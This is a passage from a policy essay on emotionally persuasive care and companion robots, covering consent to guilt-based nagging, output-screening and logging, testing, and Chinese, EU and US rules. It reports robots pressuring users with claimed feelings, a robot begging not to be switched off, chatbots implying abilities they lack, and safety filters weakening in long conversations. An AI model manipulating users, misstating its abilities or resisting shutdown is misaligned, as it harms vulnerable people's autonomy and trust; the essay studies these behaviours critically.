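Permission would not make the false statistic in the last row acceptable, because users can't give informed consent to a claim they don't know is false. The line "I'll be very upset if you don't" belongs in two rows, because the robot is both claiming a feeling and pressuring someone who refuses. The user would have to ask for this behaviour specifically, as a smoker might ask his robot to nag him.

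The use of frightening detail is the hardest behaviour to classify. A patient needs to know that skipping her pill raises her risk of a stroke, and a robot that withheld this until she gave permission would be failing her. Robots should need permission to describe the risk vividly or repeatedly, but not to state it plainly.

### Building the restriction into the robot

A manufacturer could store the permitted behaviours as a list of settings, with all optional ones off by default. In this mode, the robot would give reminders, facts and answers without praising the user or claiming to have feelings.

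The settings should be concrete, such as "remind the resident twice, then stop". This is cruder than "respect her autonomy", but she can understand it and see whether the robot follows it. Ramanayake and Nallur gave their robots general values, set as numerical weights for the resident's autonomy, her wellbeing and avoiding risk. One robot put a high value on autonomy and was very cautious. When the resident kept putting off a minor medicine such as a painkiller, it went on reminding her, because recording the missed dose and leaving her alone was riskier than its settings allowed. Two ethicists each gave this behaviour 3 out of 5. In a similar case, one of them judged a robot's repeated requests unacceptable.

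The manufacturer of a generative robot could put the settings in the prompt, but that isn't enough. Ramnauth and colleagues found that language models prompted to make small talk drifted back into giving information and assistance as the conversation went on. They instead keep the rules in a separate program that checks each reply before the robot speaks. If a reply breaks a rule, the program has the model generate another or uses a safe line prepared in advance.

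In their worked example, replies to a frustrated user must score at least 0.50 for empathy, with a tolerance of 0.05. The program therefore rejects a reply from the model that scores 0.21 but accepts one that scores 0.47. This rule requires more emotional language, but a manufacturer could use the same arithmetic to set a maximum score for appeals to guilt. The program can also track a whole conversation, and Ramnauth and colleagues used this to detect overly persistent prompting when they put a small robot called Jibo into people's homes.

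The screening is not guaranteed to catch everything, because its scores are estimates. A program that checks for appeals to guilt might easily miss "Your daughter was up late again last night."

The user also needs a switch that turns emotional behaviour off at once. China has proposed this too. The switch has to work on the robot's body as well as its words, since a robot that stops saying it is sad but still droops its head is making the same appeal. The reminders should carry on afterwards, because otherwise she might put up with the sighing to keep them. The robot shouldn't respond to the switch by asking her to reconsider.

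Logs would let someone check whether the robot kept to its settings. Each time it tried to persuade an old woman, the robot could record what it said, which setting allowed it, how she replied and whether it tried again. In Ramanayake and Nallur's simulated home, a care worker reviews the robot's interactions several times a week, and the software records which rules and past cases led to each decision. But a record of every morning the woman said no is sensitive. If her daughter could read it on the app, the log would put more pressure on her, so the woman should decide who sees it.

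### Testing what a robot might say

Scripted speech is much easier to check before release. If a robot has 400 lines, an inspector can read them all in an afternoon, assign each one a level and look up the statistics. She also has to check when the robot uses each line and how often it repeats itself, but she can find that in the program's rules.

Nobody can read everything a generative robot might say, so testers have to rely on samples. If the robot never uses guilt in 300 test conversations, it could still use it in about 1% of all conversations. If 10,000 owners each talked to the robot once a day, it could use guilt on as many as 100 of them every day. This estimate assumes that owners talk to the robot much as the testers did.

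Testing a robot in one language may not show how it behaves in another. Before testing Pepper, Ranisch and Haltaufderheide asked several versions of ChatGPT for medication reminders. All of them declined in English, but in German they wrongly implied that they could provide them. A few days later, the researchers could no longer reproduce the error in the paid version. Then a new memory feature brought it back in some of their accounts. Those were 2024 models, and newer ones may handle this request correctly. But a company can still change the model behind a robot overnight, and the robot's approval would then be based on tests of a model it no longer uses.

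Tests also need to include long conversations. In *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues (2025) looked for 14 kinds of humanlike behaviour in text chatbots. Most of them first appeared only after several exchanges, so a tester who asked a single question would have missed them. According to Daily Voice, the safety filters on two of the seven AI toys that PIRG tested in 2026 became less reliable as conversations went on.

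Testers could borrow a scoring method from *INTIMA* (2025), a set of tests for companionship in text chatbots. The method separates replies that deepen a user's attachment from those that maintain a boundary, for instance by restating that the chatbot is artificial or suggesting that the user talk to a person. For the pill robot, testers should refuse the pill repeatedly, say they are lonely, and try to switch the robot off.

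Counting a robot's manipulative cues won't show its manufacturer how much harm they do. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Most discussed public policy, money or health with a text chatbot, while others read information cards. How often the chatbot used manipulative cues did not reliably predict how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour, and the results differed between topics and countries. A manufacturer would therefore need to count the cues and separately measure their effects on people like the robot's future owners, testing the kinds of decisions the robot will try to influence.

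For medication, much of this testing may be avoidable. Ranisch and Haltaufderheide point out that older, rule-based software could easily have handled the reminders that their robot only pretended to set. A manufacturer could use fixed lines for whatever the robot says about the pill or after a refusal, and let a language model handle the rest of the conversation. The separate checks would still have to cover what the model says, because it might bring up the pill again later, while chatting about the garden.

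## Who can give permission, and what makes it valid?

IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, a set of recommendations from a large professional association of engineers, already includes a rule of this kind. Its chapter on machines that simulate emotions or respond to them covers "intimate" systems, which include robots for the close personal care of children and older people. The chapter says that designers must not build these systems to manipulate users psychologically unless the users know about the manipulation and agree to it by opting in.

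Consent was a late addition to IEEE's *Affective Computing* chapter. In a 2017 draft, the committee was thinking mainly of sex robots and asked only that users know about the manipulation. It then added "opt-in" in brackets, treating knowledge of the manipulation as agreement to it. The woman with the blood-pressure pill may know that her robot is trying to make her feel guilty without having agreed to it.

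The committee defines manipulation broadly, as influence meant to control or modify what someone does, so even telling her "It's eight o'clock" counts if the point is to get her to take the pill. It advises that users should opt in to nudges too, whether the nudge serves them or a company. They should be able to check the facts behind a nudge and find out from a log who nudged them, how and why. The committee also wants separate consent before anyone collects data on how susceptible a person is. If a company gave its home robot a customer's scores on a conformity questionnaire, as researchers did with the chatbot Charlie, it would need her agreement to that as well.

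The same chapter also says deception may be acceptable when it benefits the person deceived, which is hard to reconcile with the opt-in rule. The committee mentions care of children and older people as possible cases. The designer would have to justify the deception and an outside authority would have to certify the justification, but the user wouldn't have to agree. So the robot would need the woman's permission to make her feel guilty, but might not need it to lie for her own good about what is in the pill, even though the lie leaves her less able to judge for herself.

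### Asking before the robot starts

Babel and colleagues suggest that before people use a robot, they should go through a dialogue about who has an interest in it, what it is meant to achieve, which methods it may use and what the risks are. The dialogue would include scenarios and examples, so that users' agreement isn't "just an automatic signature" on terms they haven't read.

For the pill, the scenarios would be the most useful part of asking permission, because few people can say in the abstract whether they want "emotional encouragement". The woman could listen to "I believe in you" and "I'll be very upset if you don't", and say which she could tolerate. She should also hear what the robot would do on a morning when she feels dizzy, and what it would do after she had said no twice.

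A request for permission has to be worded plainly. Berzuk and colleagues give the example of a patient who agrees to a "tissue removal" without realising that the surgeon will take out a whole organ. A manufacturer could similarly obscure a robot's use of emotional appeals by calling it "enhanced motivational support".

 

Babel and colleagues imagine this dialogue between the user and the robot, which is a weak point in the proposal. The robot would ask for permission to persuade the user while already using its voice, gaze and presence in the room. Courts can set aside a change that an older person made to her will under undue influence, and permission that the robot coaxed out of the user deserves the same suspicion. A pharmacist or nurse could ask instead, with the robot switched off.

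The person who asks for permission has some influence over the answer. *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care* (Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues, 2025), a review of 248 publications, lists among the hazards that the person explaining a robot can withhold information. This is a good reason to keep the manufacturer's sales staff out of the consent process.

The dialogue requires paying a pharmacist for half an hour, but someone who wants only plain reminders could skip it, so the cost would fall on manufacturers who want their robots to do more. Babel and colleagues haven't tested the idea. A trial could give some buyers the dialogue and others the usual terms, and ask both groups a month later whether anything the robot did had surprised them.

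### Can an informed person still say no?

Berzuk and colleagues raise the hardest objection to any rule based on permission. However well informed a user is, they write, "it cannot be consent if the decision was not truly theirs". People's social responses to robots are partly automatic, and an explanation doesn't stop them. Babies follow a robot's gaze as they would a person's, and adults grow attached to film characters they know are invented. If guilt works the same way, the woman could understand every word of the form and still be unable to refuse the robot.

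In one experiment, a robot pressed people to carry on with menial tasks. Nearly half obeyed, even though they knew they could quit at any time. They protested repeatedly, and many thought the robot was broken or mistaken. Some said they obeyed because they didn't think a robot could respond to anything unexpected. Knowing that it was only a machine made arguing with it seem pointless to them, whereas a warning label is supposed to make people more willing to resist. As in other laboratory studies, some participants may have been deferring to the researchers rather than the robot.

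Their legal argument takes a Canadian perspective but draws much of its material from American and British law. A contract needs a "meeting of the minds", but buyers are largely responsible for informing themselves, and courts presume that people who deal face to face know whom they are dealing with. A robot undermines that presumption, because the woman can look directly at hers and still not see what it can do or whom it works for.

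Tort law, which covers wrongs such as negligence, offers her more because it protects people who haven't agreed to anything. In a 1932 case, a woman drank ginger beer from a bottle with a decomposed snail in it, and the court held that the manufacturer owed its consumers reasonable care even without a contract. Some businesses owe more. A bar profits from every drink, and every drink leaves the customer less able to decide whether to have another, so the law makes the bar partly responsible for his safety. Berzuk and colleagues think companies should have a similar responsibility if they use a robot's social behaviour to lower people's guard.

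They propose two goals for designers. The first is congruence, meaning that a robot's appearance should match its abilities so that users understand what they are dealing with. Every social robot involves some pretence, so designers should at least try to limit it to things that hardly matter to the user's decision. The second goal is autonomy. Designers can't remove all influence, but they should avoid anything that compromises a person's choice about whether to deal with the robot at all. A robot that begs its owner not to switch it off compromises that choice, even if she has given written consent.

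### Asking to be nagged

The objection is much stronger against consent given on the spot than against consent given beforehand. A patient under anaesthetic can't resist the surgeon, but her consent is valid because she gave it while she was awake. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast because he knew he wouldn't be able to resist the Sirens. Someone who asks a robot to nag her wants the nagging to be hard to ignore, so its success isn't evidence that her permission was invalid.

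Some people do want a robot to push them to study. Vonschallen, Oberle and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Based Design Requirements for Generative Social Robots in Higher Education*, interviewed six students and six lecturers about a small desktop robot that would help students study at home. Five of the twelve preferred a robot that pushes students to learn, and two found that too intrusive. But three of the five were lecturers, whom the robot wouldn't be pushing, and both objectors were students, so the students who took a clear side were split two against two. The interviewees had only watched a video of the robot, so we don't know whether the two students in favour would have felt the same after using it for a week.

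Binding oneself in advance works less well when something unforeseen happens. Suppose the woman asks in March to be nagged about her pill because she is lazy in the mornings, and in June the pill starts to make her dizzy. She gave permission because of her laziness, so a robot that keeps nagging her is no longer carrying out her plan. If she has a new reason for not taking the pill, the robot should stop nagging and suggest that she call her doctor.

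She may also have misjudged how the nagging would feel, so it would help to have a short trial and then let her decide again. If she finds it hard to refuse the robot, she may find it just as hard to tell it that she is withdrawing her permission. She therefore needs a way to withdraw without talking to it, and the permission needs an end date so that the nagging eventually stops even if she does nothing.

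With those protections, advance permission answers much of the objection. But it doesn't help people who can't imagine how the robot might influence them, even after hearing examples, or who feel unable to refuse the person asking.

### Whose permission counts?

If the woman can make her own decisions, only she can permit the robot to appeal to her emotions. Her daughter paid for the robot, but that doesn't give her a say in this, just as paying for her mother's telephone wouldn't give her a say over the calls. The daughter does have a say over the use of her own name. Both she and her mother should agree before the robot tells anyone that the daughter is lying awake.

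A parent has to decide for a young child, but that authority exists for the child's benefit. A parent can reasonably allow a robot that encourages a boy during his speech exercises, but shouldn't allow one that acts hurt when he goes out to play, since that benefits no one except perhaps a company that tracks how long he uses it. The child's own reaction should also count, and count for more as he grows up.

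Parents aren't always free to refuse, either. Berzuk and colleagues discuss a trial in which researchers had an autistic child interact with a Nao robot for about fifteen minutes. He showed fewer autistic behaviours than in class, but the researchers noted a risk of lasting attachment to the robot. If a company sold such a robot on take-it-or-leave-it terms, parents who felt that their child needed it might accept almost any terms. Separate permissions would let them accept the exercises and refuse the displays of affection.

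Someone with dementia may be able to decide about a robot in the morning but not in the evening, or may welcome it one day and push it away another. Her relatives therefore can't settle the question permanently by signing a form. In *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, Wang, Perugia and colleagues (2025) reviewed 26 studies and point out that other people usually decide how much deception is acceptable in dementia care, instead of working it out with the person concerned. They want the discussion to start from her own preferences.

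The past and present preferences of a person with dementia may conflict. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the wishes someone formed while competent should govern her later care. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that carers should give more weight to the person's interests as she now is. If a retired teacher used to call robot pets insulting but now strokes one contentedly every afternoon, taking it away to honour her old opinion would be unkind. But a robot should not put emotional pressure on her if she refused it either before or after she developed dementia.

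She also needs ways to refuse that she can manage. Leineweber and colleagues' review mentions people with dementia who couldn't find the hidden off switch on Paro, the robotic seal. If she turns away, covers the robot with a cushion or becomes upset, staff should treat that as withdrawing permission, and so should the robot if it can detect it.

Bystanders, such as a visiting grandson or a patient in the next hospital bed, can hear a robot's emotional appeals without having agreed to them. The robot might also ask the grandson to persuade his grandmother, which would put pressure on both of them. The IEEE committee recommends that robots be able to tell users apart, including adults from children, but this could mean scanning visitors' faces without their permission. It would be simpler for the robot to return to plain reminders whenever it hears a second voice. In a station or a shop, where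 hardly anyone can have given permission, a robot should use only plain speech.

### When she says no and someone else says yes

Nobody should be able to permit a robot to put emotional pressure on a competent adult who refuses it. For example, a patient's doctor can have the robot state her risk of a stroke accurately, and can also phone her. Her daughter can still phone or visit and try to make her feel guilty, but cannot have the robot do so.

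When a person no longer understands the decision, someone else may be able to give permission. For example, a man with advanced dementia might refuse to drink during a heatwave. His son, who has legal authority to decide for him, and a nurse worried about dehydration could reasonably let a robot offer him tea every half hour and play a song he likes, even if he waves it away the first few times. This is reasonable because the danger is serious, the pressure is mild, and he has always liked tea. They should first check whether his mouth is sore, since refusing may be his only way to report a problem. Someone should watch how he responds, and the permission should end with the heatwave.

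Outright lies are harder to justify, even with a relative's approval. Wang and colleagues describe a scale, also from Dresser, that runs from distracting someone or going along with their mistaken belief to lying to them, which is justified only as a last resort to prevent harm. They mention a man who began telling his wife he was going shopping because she became upset whenever he said goodbye. If a lie like this is ever the kindest option, a person should tell it, not a robot. The husband could see his wife's face as he spoke, and he had to answer for the lie if she found out. A robot might repeat it on one of her clear days, when she knew where he was.

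Relatives and clinicians also make mistakes. Leineweber and colleagues note the concern that people who consent for someone else may not understand what they are agreeing to, and list conflicts between stakeholder groups among the questions the literature hasn't settled. For emotional appeals, a workable rule is that any one key stakeholder can block them. If the son says yes and the nurse says no, the robot keeps making plain offers of tea while they resolve the disagreement. Waiting does little harm except in an emergency, which a person should be handling anyway.

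### Why the seller gets no vote

Babel and colleagues want the dialogue to show users which stakeholders are involved. The manufacturer should be included, because the woman should know that it wants her to renew her subscription. It can always refuse to offer a behaviour, but it shouldn't be able to give permission on her behalf, because it would be authorising its own influence and profiting when the robot persuades her.

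Employers raise a similar problem. For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held workshops with 22 people about robots that coach users in wellbeing. Participants in a group of four humanities researchers said they wouldn't use such a robot if their employer had access to the data. They feared having to "perform a type of wellness" and thought an employer might use the robot to silence complaints. They seemed more willing to trust a healthcare provider. Four academics are too few to show what most employees think, but their worry is reasonable. A worker exhausted by her workload may need fewer hours, and her employer has little reason to want the robot to suggest that.

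Another participant asked how users could know that the robot "has their best interests at heart". Who owns the robot is a fair first clue, though a hospital can also want compliant patients for its own reasons, such as a staff shortage. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Whether and How Social Robots Can Support Mediation* (Markelius, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar tension at universities, which both fund the support for disabled students and control much of the advice about it. Those students can also turn to student unions and campaign groups. A care home resident needs similar independent help, such as an advocate whom the home doesn't employ.

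No one should be able to give permission if they gain money or meet a target when the robot persuades a resident. Other stakes need not disqualify people. A resident's daughter may sleep better when her mother takes her pill, and every nurse would like an easier shift. A clinician who works for the operator can still advise, but someone independent should confirm any permission to override a resident's refusal.

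Permission also means little if refusing leaves someone much worse off. Axelsson and colleagues argue that people who don't want a wellbeing robot should be able to opt out without losing access to support. By the same reasoning, the woman should get her reminders whether or not she accepts the coaxing.

### A permission for one pill

Suppose the woman has gone through the scenarios with her pharmacist. She doesn't mind some teasing, but she can't bear being told that anyone is worried about her. Her permission might look like this.

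| Term | What she agrees to |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To help me take my white blood-pressure pill at eight each morning, and nothing else |
| Allowed appeals | The reason my doctor gave me; praise for the days I've managed; jokes about my being stubborn |
| Forbidden appeals | Saying or acting as if it is sad, worried or disappointed; mentioning my daughter's feelings; frightening descriptions of strokes; selling me anything |
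| Limit on repetition | One reminder, and one more after fifteen minutes if I haven't answered; if I say no, it may ask once whether I feel unwell, then it stops until tomorrow |
| If I feel unwell | No persuasion at all; it offers to call the surgery |
| Who finds out | The surgery, if I miss three days running; my daughter only if I say so |
| Expiry | Two weeks as a trial, then three months if I renew it; after that, plain reminders only |
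| How to withdraw | Say "no more coaxing", press the button on its back, or ask the pharmacist; it takes effect at once and the robot doesn't argue |

One of the students suggested a similar limit on repetition to Vonschallen and colleagues. She thought a robot might try once or twice, but should then accept the answer and say, "Okay, that's fine."

Other people would fill in the form differently. A man who has skipped his pills for years might allow five reminders and ask the robot to mention his grandchildren. That would be his choice, provided he could still withdraw permission on a bad morning and the grandchildren's parents didn't mind.

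The form leaves out who will decide whether to renew it if the woman's memory fails. She should settle this while she can, because she may not want the decision to fall to the daughter who reads the app. She could name someone now and write down which of these appeals she would still refuse.

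## What do laws and standards already restrict?

The official proposal that deals most directly with emotional robots comes from China. On 2 December 2026, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a plan to write a mandatory ethics standard for humanoid robots. 周 and 张 (2026), in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求*, report for the state news agency Xinhua that the standard would:

- make robots identify themselves as robots for as long as they are switched on
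- limit "excessive emotional companionship"
- forbid robots to lead users into emotional dependence
- require the user's active agreement before any intimate physical contact
- require a one-click control that turns off the robot's emotional mode

None of this is law yet. The ministry is taking comments on its plan for the standard until 9 December, and the detailed text could differ considerably. *China's humanoid-robot draft proposes one-touch emotional-mode control* (AiSeek, 2026), from a news-summary website, gives a schedule of 18 months, so the standard might be ready in mid-2028. *China wants humanoid robots to have a one-click off switch for emotions* (Stan, 2026) reports that the robot makers UBTech, Unitree and Agibot are helping to draft it. These companies know what their robots can do, but they also have an interest in a definition of "excessive" that restricts them less.

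Some press reports of the proposal contain mistakes. The Straits Times' *China plans rules to stop people falling for robots* (2026) dates it to 2 November, a month too early. *China proposes new rules to regulate humanoid robot emotional bonds* (2026), from the Ghanaian news site The New Statesman, wrongly includes a requirement for parental consent for children under 14, which comes from China's separate rules on chatbots. The same article says the ministry doesn't want basic companionship functions put behind a paywall. 周 and 张 don't mention this, but such a rule would be useful because it would stop a company from silencing a lonely customer's robot when her subscription runs out.

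Under this standard, a robot would have to ask before hugging the woman with the blood-pressure pill, but not before telling her it was worried about her. Its emotional mode could be on by default, and she would have to turn it off herself. The ministry hasn't yet explained what "emotional mode" covers. If it covers only the robot's own displays of feeling, the robot could still tell her that her daughter had lain awake, even with the mode off.

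The standard would apply only to humanoids. Paro is a seal and Miko 3 is a small robot on wheels, so neither would need the switch, although people with dementia and young children use them. China's science ministry covers more kinds of robot in guidelines it issued on 30 November. According to Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026), robots must not hide that they are machines, and developers of robots for children, older people and people with disabilities should prevent emotional manipulation and over-reliance. However, these are guidelines for research and development, and the part about manipulation is worded as a recommendation ("should").

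### China's rules for chatbots that act human

Since 15 July 2026, China has had binding rules for AI services that imitate a person's character, way of thinking and style of communication to provide continuing emotional interaction. According to the law firm City-Yuwa's full Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), providers may not pander to users in ways that induce emotional dependence and damage their real relationships. They also may not use manipulation to lead users into unreasonable decisions that harm their rights and interests.

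The second ban would probably not stop the pill robot from making the woman feel guilty, because taking a tablet her doctor prescribed is not obviously unreasonable and may do her good. The ban would apply more easily if the robot used the same guilt to make her renew a subscription she couldn't afford.

Two other articles may do more. Under Article 10, a provider may not make it a goal of the service to replace users' social contacts, control their psychology or get them addicted. An inspector could check this by asking what the company rewarded its software for. Under Article 19, the service must stop promptly when a user asks to leave and may not keep her there by continuing the conversation. All five tactics that kept people talking to the chatbot Jessie would seem to break that rule, including the hint of something to come, which users hardly minded.

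The rules don't mention robots, but they don't require a screen, since their definition includes emotional care and companionship through text, images, audio, video "and so on". *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the law firm Han Kun, uses children's companion toys as its example of emotional AI with a body. The guide also warns companies that one product can fall under several sets of rules. Jing Daily's *AI toys are teaching Chinese Gen Alpha friendship* also describes companion robots as subject to the new limits. A robot that chats with the woman every day and says it cares about her therefore probably counts, while one that only announces the time does not.

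Some of the rules fit robots badly. Providers must remind users of the time after every two hours of continuous use, which makes sense for a teenager who spends the evening on an app. But someone who talks to a robot for three minutes at a time, twenty times a day, would never trigger the reminder.

段 and colleagues, who are lawyers, argue that a body doesn't necessarily make emotional influence stronger. They suggest that people may project more onto a voice or a line of text because nothing about it reminds them of its limits. This seems to conflict with the experiments in which people cooperated more with a robot in the room than with one on a screen. But those experiments mostly measured whether people did what a robot asked in a single session, so 段 and colleagues could still be right about attachment.

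Companion robots may also need approval before they go on sale. China's 2026 rules on AI ethics reviews require outside experts to check certain research, including work on systems that combine humans and machines and strongly affect people's behaviour, emotions or health. 段 and colleagues think companion robots could fall into this group. Such a review would be a step toward the pre-approval trials that Sharkey and Sharkey want. However, an expert review of a company's documents is much cheaper and much less informative than a trial.

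The fines for breaking China's chatbot rules are small. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), the highest fine is 200,000 yuan, about $30,000, and it applies only where a violation has endangered someone's life or health and caused harm. A company with 10,000 customers who each pay $99 a year, the price of Miko's subscription, takes in $990,000, so the largest fine would be about 3% of its annual sales. The authorities can also order a company to stop providing the service, which would be a much stronger deterrent.

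董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the rules for being vague in their definitions and unclear about which companies they bind. A robot's maker often rents its language model from another company, and each might say the other is the provider. 董 and 汪 also object that the rules use a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable. They want regulators to consider people's mental state, which would help someone who has just been widowed, whatever her age.

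### What the EU's ban on manipulation covers

The European Union's AI Act has prohibited some manipulation since 2 February 2025. The first ban in Article 5 applies only if all of these conditions hold:

1. An AI system uses subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. The technique aims to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
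3. She therefore makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.
4. The decision causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Suppose the woman's robot tells her, "I'll be very upset if you don't," and she gives in. A regulator could argue that the line is manipulative and that she would not otherwise have taken the pill. But she knows what the pill is for, so the robot probably did not impair her ability to make an *informed* decision. The last condition is even harder to meet, because taking one prescribed tablet is unlikely to cause significant harm. The argument would be much stronger if the pill made her dizzy, the robot kept pressing her to take it every day, and she fell.

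A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It doesn't require a manipulative technique, so it could apply to a robot that takes advantage of an old woman's poor memory. It still requires material distortion and significant harm. The Act's preamble states that such harm can build up over time, which matters for a robot that makes the same small request every morning. The ban doesn't list loneliness or grief, although a regulator might try to treat either as a social situation.

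In February 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on these bans, with examples. In one, a chatbot uses subliminal techniques to help people give up smoking. The Commission concludes that the chatbot is unlikely to cause significant harm, because the health benefits outweigh the temporary discomfort of quitting. In another, a toy keeps children interested by praising them for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture, and the Commission treats that as prohibited exploitation.

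The smoking example shows that the ban has little to do with consent. Article 5 doesn't apply when a company influences people in a way they can't perceive, if the results are good for them. Other laws might still require consent, but Article 5 doesn't address the objection someone could have to being steered at all.

The guidelines treat a person's consent to being influenced as evidence of lawful persuasion rather than manipulation. Lawful persuasion may appeal to emotions as well as reason if it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people free to choose. The Act's preamble also protects lawful medical treatment, including psychological treatment and physical rehabilitation, and lists explicit consent from the patient or their legal representative among the standards it should meet. A physiotherapy robot is therefore unlikely to breach Article 5 by firmly encouraging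 a patient who has agreed to it.

Whether the Act applies can depend on who wrote the robot's lines, because its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. The Act covers a generative robot that generates "you'd let her lie awake over one pill?", but it may not cover a simple scripted robot that says the same sentence, even though the woman would feel equally guilty.

The Act's disclosure rule, Article 50, has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers must design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is already obvious to a reasonably observant person. It usually is obvious with a plastic robot that has a screen for a face, so the rule matters more for lifelike machines, such as the UBTech humanoid with silicone skin that The New Statesman describes, and for AI voices on the telephone. The rule doesn't require providers to disclose who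 profits from the advice these systems give.

Consumer law is older and in some ways stricter. The EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices bans certain sales tactics outright, with no need to prove harm. These include telling customers that the trader's job or livelihood will be in danger if they don't buy, and directly urging children in an advertisement to buy something or to persuade their parents to. A robot that said "If you cancel, they'll switch me off" would come very close to the first, though a lawyer could object that the robot isn't the trader. The directive's general ban on aggressive practices, including undue influence, might apply instead. These rules don't cover the pill example, because nobody is selling her the pill through the robot.

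### A European proposal for children

On 17 September 2026 the Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would regulate AI companions and general chatbots that minors can use. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) explains that providers would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Unlike Article 5 of the AI Act, this rule wouldn't require proof of significant harm. Providers would have to assess the risk before release, and all but the smallest companies would have to keep monitoring it afterwards.

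Roeingh points out that it is hard to predict when attachment will turn into dependence. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed her and promise to always be there. Each remark seems harmless alone, and the same companion may affect a child of 10 quite differently from a teenager of 17. A regulator could start with easier cases, such as a robot that covers its face when a child wants to leave, as Miko did in tests.

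The proposal would also stop these systems, by default, from using what a minor told them in earlier conversations. This would make it harder for a robot to act like an old friend. The proposal makes an exception for safety, because a chatbot that could not use what a child had said about suicidal thoughts could miss a serious danger. An exception for speech exercises that a parent has agreed to would also make sense, because a robot that helps with them needs to know which sounds the child struggled with last week.

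Social networks, video platforms and games would not be allowed to activate built-in companions automatically. How far these rules apply to toys and robots will depend on the final definitions. A talking teddy bear that uses the same language model as a companion app poses much the same risk, so it would be strange to regulate only the app.

### American laws on companion chatbots

California and New York have companion chatbot laws written with apps in mind. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines a companion chatbot as an AI system with a natural language interface that gives adaptive, humanlike responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many interactions. The definition doesn't require a screen. The law excludes stand-alone smart speakers, but only if they neither sustain a relationship nor produce output likely to arouse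 emotion. The law would therefore seem to cover a home robot that tells its owner it missed her, as well as many AI toys.

New York's definition, which took effect in November 2025, is narrower. It covers only systems that remember earlier conversations, ask unprompted questions about emotions *and* keep up a dialogue about personal matters. The pill robot would qualify if it remembered that the woman had slept badly, asked the next day whether she was still feeling low and talked to her about her daughter, but not if it only reminded her about tablets.

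Neither the New York law nor the California law forbids a robot covered by it to tell an adult that it will be sad if she leaves. Both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours if it continues. California requires a notice for adults only if a reasonable person could be misled into thinking she was talking to a human, which will seldom happen with a robot she can see. When a company knows that a user is a minor, California requires it to disclose that the user is dealing with AI and, by default, to remind the user every three hours to take a break.

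The California legislature has considered going further with another bill, SB 300. Mills (2026), in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*, reports that the bill included measures against manipulative engagement techniques and emotional dependence when it cleared an Assembly committee in August 2026. Connecticut also has a law, SB 5, which Mills describes as aimed at protecting minors.

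Lawsuits may put more pressure on companies than these notices do. SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue for damages without waiting for a regulator. 段 and colleagues describe a Florida case about Character.AI, a companion chatbot service, in which a federal court was willing to treat the app as a product whose design could be defective. The ruling came early in the case, and Mills reports that the parties to five wrongful-death cases settled in January 2026. Whether an app is a product is a difficult question for judges, but it would not arise for a robot sold as a physical object.

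### Voluntary standards for robots

Engineers had guidance on these problems before legislators began writing laws about them. BS 8611, which the British Standards Institution published in 2016 and revised in 2023, is a guide to the ethical design of robots. Under it, designers look for ethical hazards as they would for sharp edges or exposed wires, then assess and reduce the risk of each. The hazards include deception and anthropomorphism. The 2016 edition advises designers to avoid deceiving people through a robot's behaviour or appearance, and to avoid *unnecessary* anthropomorphism.

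That word leaves room for interpretation, since a company can say that its companion robot needs a sad face to do its job. BS 8611 is also a set of recommendations, so a manufacturer can ignore it without breaking any law. It has more force when a hospital or care home writes it into a contract, because the supplier then has to show what it did about each hazard.

IEEE 7014, published in 2024, is about "emulated empathy", meaning systems that recognise people's emotions, respond to them or simulate emotions of their own. An expressive home robot fits that description well. The standard is voluntary and mainly concerns how developers should consider and document ethical issues as they build such a system. It may help a design team ask better questions, but the woman couldn't use it to stop her robot from sighing.

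In 2017, IEEE also began P7008, a standard specifically on nudging by robots and other autonomous systems. The project's definition of nudges covered both open and hidden attempts to influence a user's behaviour or emotions. P7008 had still not been published as a standard when IEEE 7014 came out in 2024. The delay is understandable, since philosophers disagree about which nudges are manipulative, but it leaves manufacturers without a standard for the kind of influence that a pill robot uses most.

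### Who has to act first?

These instruments protect people in five ways, and most of them combine two or three.

| Method | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| A ban that the user can't waive | Inducing dependence, in China's chatbot rules and planned humanoid standard; seriously harmful manipulation, in the AI Act; features likely to make minors dependent, in the KIDS Act proposal |
| Disclosure that the system is a machine | China's chatbot rules, guidelines and planned standard; the AI Act; California; New York |
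| Consent beforehand | A guardian's consent for under-14s, in China's chatbot rules; intimate contact, in the planned humanoid standard |
| Off by default | Memory of a minor's earlier conversations, in the KIDS Act proposal |
| A switch to turn it off | Emotional mode, in the planned humanoid standard |

Disclosure is the most common method and probably the weakest for robots. 段 and colleagues expect people to become dependent much less often when they clearly know they are dealing with a machine, but they offer no evidence for this. The residents who grew attached to Pepper in their retirement villages could see that it was a robot.

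The bans are stronger, but they mostly apply only when a regulator can show that dependence, an unreasonable decision or significant harm has occurred or is likely. Ordinary pressure, such as a robot's sad remark over breakfast, meets none of these thresholds.

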